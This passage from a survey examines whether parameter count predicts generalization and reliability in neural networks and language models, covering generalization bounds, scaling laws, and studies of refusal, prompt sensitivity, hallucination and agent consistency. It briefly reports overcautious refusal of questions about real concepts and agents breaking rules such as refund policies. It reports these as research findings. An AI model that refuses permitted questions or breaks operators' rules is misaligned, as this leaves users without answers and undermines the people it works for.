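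The token bounds guarantee more than knowledge of common word sequences. Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same bound for a simple model that predicts each token from the previous few, and the best bound they got was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2. But the guarantee covers only other tokens that could have followed the contexts in the dataset. It doesn't cover new contexts, such as a question that nobody has written before. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, so memorizing the one in the dataset isn't enough. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, they also found a 97.9 percent correlation between accuracy on other tasks and an estimate of the loss that the theorem limits. However, the bound on that loss rose as the models grew, even though the loss itself fell.

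### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved limits on how tight generalization bounds can be in overparameterized settings, where there are too few training examples for any algorithm to learn everything the class of classifiers can express. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution.

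Their first theorem is about formulas that use only the training set and the trained classifier. Suppose that a class of classifiers can label 1,000 images in every possible way, that the true labels are a random choice among these, and that there are 500 training examples. Compare two algorithms:

- The **lucky algorithm** happens to favor the true labeling and outputs it because it fits the training data. Its true error is zero.
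- The **random algorithm** picks at random from all the labelings that fit the training data. It mislabels about half of the images it hasn't seen, so its true error is at least about 25 percent.

Every combination of training set and classifier is equally likely under both algorithms. A formula that doesn't use the algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and the best compromise between 0 and 25 percent is off by 12.5 points. In general, for VC dimension $d$ and $n \le d/2$ examples, any such formula is off by at least about

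$$\frac{d-n}{4d},$$

which is at least one eighth, about half the time or more for at least one of the two kinds of algorithm. A valid upper bound has to allow for the random algorithm, so it overstates the error of the lucky one. Gastpar and colleagues think this applies to bounds based on VC dimension, norms, margins and sharpness, and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. Unlike the 2019 result of Nagarajan and Kolter, it doesn't depend on how anyone proves the bound.

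Their second theorem allows the formula to use a complete description of the training algorithm. This helps in some cases, such as an algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs the same classifier, where the training error is already a good estimate of the true error. But if an algorithm learns some problems well, its true error must be hard to estimate on others.

Parity functions are an example. A parity function selects some of the input bits, and its output depends on whether an odd number of them are ones. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits, there are 50 training examples, and the algorithm chooses a parity function that uses only the first 50 bits whenever one fits the examples. If the true function is one of these, the algorithm often finds it and has zero error. If the true function also uses later bits, a function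 of the first 50 often fits the examples anyway, so the algorithm chooses it and mislabels half of new inputs. The algorithm and the training set can be the same in both cases, so no formula based on them can reliably predict the error.

Gastpar and colleagues proved that for every algorithm with a preference of this kind, any estimate is off by at least 25 points at least 14 percent of the time on some parity functions. For a similar problem with 11 possible labels, it is off by at least 45 points more than 40 percent of the time, while choosing between the two possible errors by coin flip would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

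Neural networks can represent parity functions, and some specially designed ones can learn them, but these problems are very different from ordinary image classification. The first theorem also relies on labels that may be unrelated to the images. Neither theorem rules out a tight bound for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data. A loose bound could also still rank networks correctly, and researchers can still measure error on held-out data.

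Dziugaite and Roy's bound is therefore compatible with both theorems. Gastpar and colleagues say it relies on an unstated assumption, for example that training on MNIST finds a flat minimum close to the initial weights. They want authors to state such assumptions so that readers know where a bound should be tight. They acknowledge the opposing view that uniform tightness doesn't matter, since anyone can compute a bound for a trained network and see whether it is informative.

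### Measures that change when the error doesn't

Zhang and Louis tested a more modest requirement than tightness. A change in training that barely affects a network's test error shouldn't reverse the behavior of a measure meant to explain that error.

The path norm, one of the better measures in the 2019 ranking test, did not track test error in the ResNet-50 experiment on clothing images. Changing the optimizer altered both the size of the norm and its trend as the training set grew. The norm fell steadily with SGD with momentum, but went down and up with Adam at the same learning rate. With Adam at a tenth of that rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error was similar in all three cases.

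Adding wrong labels to the training data also changed the direction of the trend. More wrong labels raised the test error, but whether the path norm rose or fell depended on Adam's learning rate. Dividing by the margin didn't solve the problem. The parameter count was among the most stable measures, but only because training can't change it.

Many networks contain normalization layers that cancel the effect of the weights' overall size. Zhang and Louis proved that raising the learning rate exponentially in such networks, and adjusting the weight decay to match, produces ever larger weights but exactly the same predictions at every step. If the weights grow by an additional 0.01 percent per step, after 100,000 steps they are about 22,000 times as large as in the original run. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights grows with them.

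A leading PAC-Bayes measure, which combines the norm of the weights with how much noise they tolerate, was less sensitive to training settings but barely reflected how hard the dataset was. For the same architecture and settings, it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, its values fell at almost the same rate on all three datasets, while the test error fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. Tests that rank networks trained on a single dataset can't detect this failure.

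### A bound based on functions

As an alternative, Zhang and Louis use a bound that doesn't involve the trained weights. It depends on the probability $p$ that a network with random weights happens to fit all the training labels. One can derive a bound of this kind from the PAC-Bayes theorem by letting $Q$ be the prior restricted to weights that fit the labels. The divergence is then $\log(1/p)$, and the sharper version of the theorem gives

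$$\text{error}(Q) \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\log(1/p) + \log(n/\delta)}{n-1}\right).$$

With 10,000 examples and $p = e^{-1000}$, the bound is 9.6 percent. For random labels in a two-class problem, $p$ averages $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound is 50 percent, which is the expected error. A tiny probability can therefore still give a useful guarantee, as long as it is much larger than the probability of fitting random labels.

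Zhang and Louis estimate $p$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide networks. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound was close to the actual error, ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty and followed the effect of adding more data. It also rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

The bound is stable partly because it leaves out the details of training. It gives the same value for every optimizer and learning rate, so it can't distinguish between two trained versions of the same architecture. The Gaussian process also can't represent feature learning, in which a network changes its internal features to suit the data. Feature learning can strongly affect how quickly error falls with more data, and it may be why some networks outperform their very wide counterparts. Zhang and Louis therefore treat the bound as a reference for testing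 other measures.

### All of these results assume source data

The PAC-Bayes, compression and function-based bounds limit the error on new examples from the training distribution. The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues and the tests by Zhang and Louis also concern that distribution. None of these results limits the error on data from a different distribution, and the 2023 paper on language models leaves generalization beyond the training distribution to future work.

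Even a perfectly tight bound of this kind would give nearly the same value for all the lymph node models with 95 percent source accuracy, although some of them did no better than chance at the new hospital.

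## 2020 to 2026: parameter count, loss and reliability in language models

Larger language models are better at predicting text, even though the generalization guarantees for them are often weaker. The improvement is regular enough that developers use it to plan training runs, and it is the best evidence that parameter count can predict performance. Parameter count is a much poorer guide to reliability, such as whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question or indicates when it has no information about a subject.

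### Loss falls as models and datasets grow

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When neither data nor training time limited the models, loss was proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the parameter count. Each doubling of the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5 percent.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 models that also includes the number of training tokens, $D$:

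$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The loss here is an average per token, measured with natural logarithms. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and the loss added by limited data.

This resembles the classical split into approximation and estimation error, but classical estimation error rises with model size, which produces the U-shaped curve. The data term in this formula doesn't depend on $N$, so a larger model trained on the same text always has a lower predicted loss.

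The generalization gap also matters less for large language models than for image classifiers. Developers have typically trained these models on most of their text only once, so the loss on each new batch is close to the loss on unseen text. The gap is therefore usually small, which leaves little for a capacity measure to predict.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a larger model must be trained on less data. In 2022 DeepMind tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters as its earlier Gopher, on almost five times as much text. The last row of the table applies the formula to the size and amount of data of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024.

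| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly all the tasks Hoffmann and colleagues tried, and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The Llama row illustrates how a model with one thirty-fifth of Gopher's parameters could have a lower loss, but it is only an illustration because Meta used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

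The exact constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using data they recovered from the original figures, and got different values. Their values predict a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model still has the lower predicted loss, but by a smaller margin than with the original constants.

Newer models may also improve faster than such formulas suggest. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss on the company's own code. METR, an AI evaluation organization, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each doubling of parameters or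 data reduces loss by less than the previous one.

### Total and active parameters

For many recent models, "parameter count" can mean two very different numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a routing network picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters the model uses for one token.

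Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 8 of them for each token. It has about 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count determines most of the computation per token. Adding experts without raising the active count usually lowers the loss, but by less than if the model used all the added parameters for every token.

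Total and active parameter counts can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion total parameters, about 15 times as many as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, but only 5.1 billion active parameters, fewer than the smaller model. Studies that call a model "large" without saying which count they mean may therefore be hard to compare.

### The training text determines loss on other data

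A model's loss on text like its training data doesn't settle how well it does on other material. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how the two are related, using over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They found that

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are a model's losses on two datasets, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses it could reach on them, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. If two models lie on the same curve and have the same loss on one dataset, they also have the same loss on the other.

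They then retrained the models, changing one thing at a time. Changing the depth, width, learning rate or weight decay left the curve unchanged. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text very differently, had little effect. Only changing the training text moved the curve substantially.

Each model had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. The task loss is the loss on the correct answers to questions from five benchmarks.

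| Model | Parameters | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 417 million | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Llama | 417 million | C4 (web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | 365 million | C4 | 3.67 | 4.92 |
| Llama | 417 million | The Pile (mixed sources) | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The first two models have the same architecture, size and average loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Most of that difference comes from MMLU. The model trained on The Pile has the lowest loss on general text but does worse on the tasks than the model trained on educational pages.

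This is the language-model counterpart of the line that *Accuracy on the Line* found for image classifiers. Parameters help move a model along the curve, and the training text determines which curve it is on. However, the main models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had only about 420 million parameters. The researchers think a different pattern is unlikely at larger sizes, but they didn't rule it out.

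The results also concern loss rather than accuracy. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, followed the predicted curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

### Larger models refuse less often

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature* in 2024. They tested older versions of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM on problems such as addition, anagrams and science questions. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, counting a response as avoidant if the model declined to answer or evaded the question.

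Models that were larger and trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers that replaced the evasions were wrong. Suppose a small model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a large one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The large model is right twice as often, but a user who trusts every answer will accept 35 wrong answers from it, compared with 20 from the small model.

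Zhou and colleagues also found that the models still made mistakes on problems people consider easy, so users couldn't identify a range of difficulty where the models were safe to trust. Size and instruction training often changed together in the models they compared, so it is hard to attribute the results to size alone. These models are several generations old, but later studies examined similar failures in newer ones.

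### Rewording the question

A reliable model should do equally well when a user rephrases the instructions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten instruction-trained models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks, giving each model the same 500 examples per benchmark in several prompt formats. Spread is a model's best accuracy minus its worst over four of these formats.

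If larger models were more robust, size and spread would have a negative rank correlation. Spearman's rho was 0.26 for the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), 0.47 for relations between sentences (MNLI), −0.24 for news topics (AG News), 0.02 for ARC-Challenge and 0.30 for harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro). None of these values is significant at the 5 percent level, which with ten models requires a rho of about 0.65 in either direction. A moderate effect of size therefore remains possible, but a strong, consistent benefit is unlikely in this size range.

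One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, strongly influences these correlations. It is the third-largest model and had the widest spread on all five benchmarks. Without it, every correlation falls, and the range becomes roughly −0.44 to 0.38. Its wide spread may partly come from the scoring, because this model tends to reason before answering and the test stopped each response after 32 tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a related problem in a fifth prompt format, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their scoring program missed many correct answers in the middle of a sentence, so they left that format out of the spread.

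Comparing models from the same family removes some of the other differences. These are the spreads in percentage points, from the smaller model to the larger one:

| Family | Parameters | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 → 3 billion | 20.2 → 27.0 | 11.0 → 11.0 | 41.4 → 53.6 | 9.8 → 9.8 | 3.6 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 → 4 billion | 29.6 → 45.6 | 16.0 → 25.4 | 46.4 → 49.4 | 17.6 → 37.0 | 14.4 → 15.6 |
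| Qwen 2.5 | 3 → 7.6 billion | 2.8 → 9.6 | 40.2 → 21.8 | 61.0 → 23.6 | 5.4 → 4.8 | 8.4 → 18.8 |

The larger model had the wider spread in 10 of the 15 comparisons and the narrower one in 3. But a weak model, such as one that always guesses, can appear robust by this measure because it does badly with every prompt.

The placement of the instruction, which papers rarely report, had the largest effects. On the film reviews and news stories, putting it before the text, separate from the final request for an answer, lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points for the five models tested in most detail. On film reviews, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, lost 6 points, while Mistral-7B, with almost twice as many parameters, lost 45.

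Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test on 46 models in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They turned each of 541 instructions into a group of ten similar ones by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra request or changing a detail such as the required word count. A model passed a group only if it followed all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 95.9 percent of the original instructions and passed 78.4 percent of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3 percent. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 58.0 and 22.2 percent, a relative drop of 61.8 percent.

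Part of this apparent advantage for large models comes from requiring ten successes in a row, which lowers the pass rate much more when accuracy is low. A model that followed each instruction independently with a probability of 95.9 percent would pass 66 percent of the groups, while one with a probability of 58 percent would pass only 0.4 percent. Both tested models did better than independence would predict, since a model that can follow one version of an instruction can often follow the others.

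Parameter count alone doesn't determine performance on this test either. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original instructions but 7th when it had to follow all ten versions. Rejection sampling generates several responses and discards those that seem to fail. Using this method, Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model without it.

### Irrelevant and misleading text

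Models that search the web or use tools often receive text that doesn't help. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues added three kinds of distractor to the questions in 11 datasets: random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleading passages written to resemble the question. The misleading passages usually harmed performance the most.

The average of the 11 scores is a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. The table also gives the drop in the ordinary mean for the same results.

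| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Drop in harmonic mean | Drop in ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 4 billion | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 80.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 30 billion | 3 billion | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 34.2% | 24.7% |

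The use of a harmonic mean explains much of the most dramatic result. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on one customer-service dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8 percent, which was enough to pull its mean down to 6.3 percent.

The two largest models lost the least by either average, so models with more total parameters seem somewhat more resistant to misleading text. The number of active parameters doesn't explain the pattern, since gpt-oss-120b has fewer active parameters than the 8-billion-parameter model. But the models also come from different companies and were trained differently, so the closest comparison is between the two Qwen3 models. They did about equally badly with misleading passages, but with random documents the larger one lost 15 percent of its harmonic mean and the smaller one lost 23 percent.

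Lee and colleagues also found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models wrote more reasoning before answering. They call this "inverse scaling," but the term here refers to the length of the reasoning, not parameter count.

### Concepts that don't exist

Questions about invented terms test more directly whether models can detect the limits of their knowledge. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined parts of real names and technical terms into more than 60,000 plausible new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry," and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The correct answer is that the model doesn't recognize the term, and any other answer counts as a hallucination.

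They compared models of different sizes on a subset of the terms and names, using four kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers, and the last column gives the average over all eight combinations.

| Model | "What does this term mean?" | "Where did this event take place?" and similar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.8% | 33.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9% | 24.8% | 13.2% |
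| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 18.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.0% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.7% | 43.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.9% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Larger Qwen3 models were generally more reliable up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse on average than the 4-billion-parameter one. The comparison between two Llama models is weaker evidence about the effect of size because they are from different releases.

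Models of similar size also differed widely. On the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3 percent of its answers and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3 percent. Training evidently has a large effect on whether a model abstains instead of hallucinating.

A low rate can also come from excessive caution, since a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Jung and Gonen found that some of the best models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, declined relatively often to answer questions about real, common concepts.

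### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The claim in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is about how errors accumulate within one long answer, although the title suggests that larger models are less reliable. For each model, Chakrabarti estimated the share of factual claims that were unsupported at the start of an answer and the percentage by which that share had risen by the end.

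These results are for six Qwen3 models on a set of questions that call for long, factual answers. The final share is the first estimate multiplied by the rise.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
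| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The share of unsupported claims rises from the beginning of an answer to the end, and the relative rise is about 11 times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest, mostly because the biggest model starts from a lower share. In percentage points, the rise is greatest at 4 billion parameters, and the share at the end of the answer falls with every increase in size. The largest of these models is therefore still the best choice for accurate claims, though the beginning of its answer is more reliable than the end.

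The pattern is similar but less regular on two other sets of questions, where the overall share of supported claims dropped slightly between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Chakrabarti also found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim than when it followed a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter one.

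### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching the web or changing a customer's booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each agent five times on each of 191 tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little.

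Rabanser and colleagues report that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but often less consistent. Safety here means breaking few rules, such as those about refunds, and causing little harm when breaking them. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts.

The definition of consistency may also contribute. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency in outcomes is

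$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

averaged over all tasks. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1. An agent that learns to solve a previously impossible task three times out of five therefore becomes more useful and less consistent. Someone choosing between two agents needs to look at accuracy as well, since a weak agent can be perfectly consistent by failing every time.

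The comparison also doesn't measure parameter count, because all 15 models are closed and their developers generally don't publish model sizes. "Larger" effectively means the bigger and more expensive models in a company's range, which may also have been trained differently.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured inconsistency with a different formula, which separates it from accuracy. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

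$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Variance here comes from repeated runs of one trained model, rather than from training on different samples as in the classical theory of the U-shaped curve, so it can rise or fall with model size for different reasons.

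They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence." This share can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if scaling up a model lowers squared bias from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, total error falls by 64 percent, but error-incoherence rises from 20 to 44 percent because squared bias falls by a larger proportion than variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Error fell with model size in every group. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on the easiest questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy.

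The effect was clearer in small transformers trained to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct objective before they could reliably follow a long sequence of steps toward it.

Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than parameter count did. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for the same length, even though the larger ones were more accurate. Averaging answers reduced variance in proportion to one over the number of answers, as expected. Someone who can run a model repeatedly may need less compute to reduce inconsistent errors this way than by using a bigger model. Averaging doesn't correct bias, and it is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

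### A theorem in favor of size

One recent paper argues that greater capacity does make language models more robust. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their theorem covers a simplified transformer with one layer that solves linear regression problems. If someone can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$, the worst-case error is at most

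$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}} + \text{a term of order } \frac{1}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of input features, $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $n$. The capacity measure $m$ is the dimension of each attention head, which is one of the parts a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. It isn't the parameter count. The paper concludes that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the head dimension would double it.

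In simulations with head dimensions from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. The proof is less convincing on the central point, because the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales with head dimension. The proof shows that the ideal model performs ridge regression and derives a limit on how sensitive its predictions are, but that limit doesn't contain $m$.

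Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a few labeled examples of safe and unsafe text, reversed some of the labels, and looked for the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70 percent. With eight examples, this share rose with size among Qwen2.5 models, from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, however, it was 0.60 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.57 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

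The two models have the same head dimension, but the smaller one has 36 layers and the larger one 28. The paper attributes the result to depth and calls raw parameter count a noisy predictor. In an exception to the depth pattern, a Cerebras model with 24 layers tolerated fewer wrong labels than one with 12 layers and the same head dimension.

These limits are also hard to interpret. The paper describes reversing at most half of the labels, which doesn't explain how the limits could reach 0.60. A model that learned from labels that were mostly wrong should give wrong answers. If it stays accurate, that suggests it relied on earlier training to distinguish safe from unsafe text.

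Across the 21 models, accuracy with correct labels strongly predicted the share of wrong labels a model could tolerate (correlation 0.90). Models that couldn't do the task with correct labels tolerated almost no wrong ones, whatever their capacity. This matches the results for image classifiers on many distribution shifts, where capacity measures added little to what source accuracy already predicted.

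### Parameter counts in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses parameter count to help decide which rules apply to a model. One of its explanatory recitals describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, as showing significant generality. This helps identify "general-purpose" models, whose developers must provide technical documentation that includes the number of parameters.

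The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk." It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and parameter count is one of several criteria it must consider, along with training data, computing power and the number of users.

The threshold for systemic risk therefore depends on both parameters and data. By the $6ND$ formula, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach it after about 24 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla, which has the same number of parameters, used only 6 percent of that computation. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also used computation to identify general-purpose models. Its main indicator is more than $10^{23}$ operations, combined with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video.

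None of these rules treats a model as more or less reliable because of its size. The Act separately requires systems for high-risk uses, including some in medicine and hiring, to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this, and they can't substitute a parameter count for that measurement.
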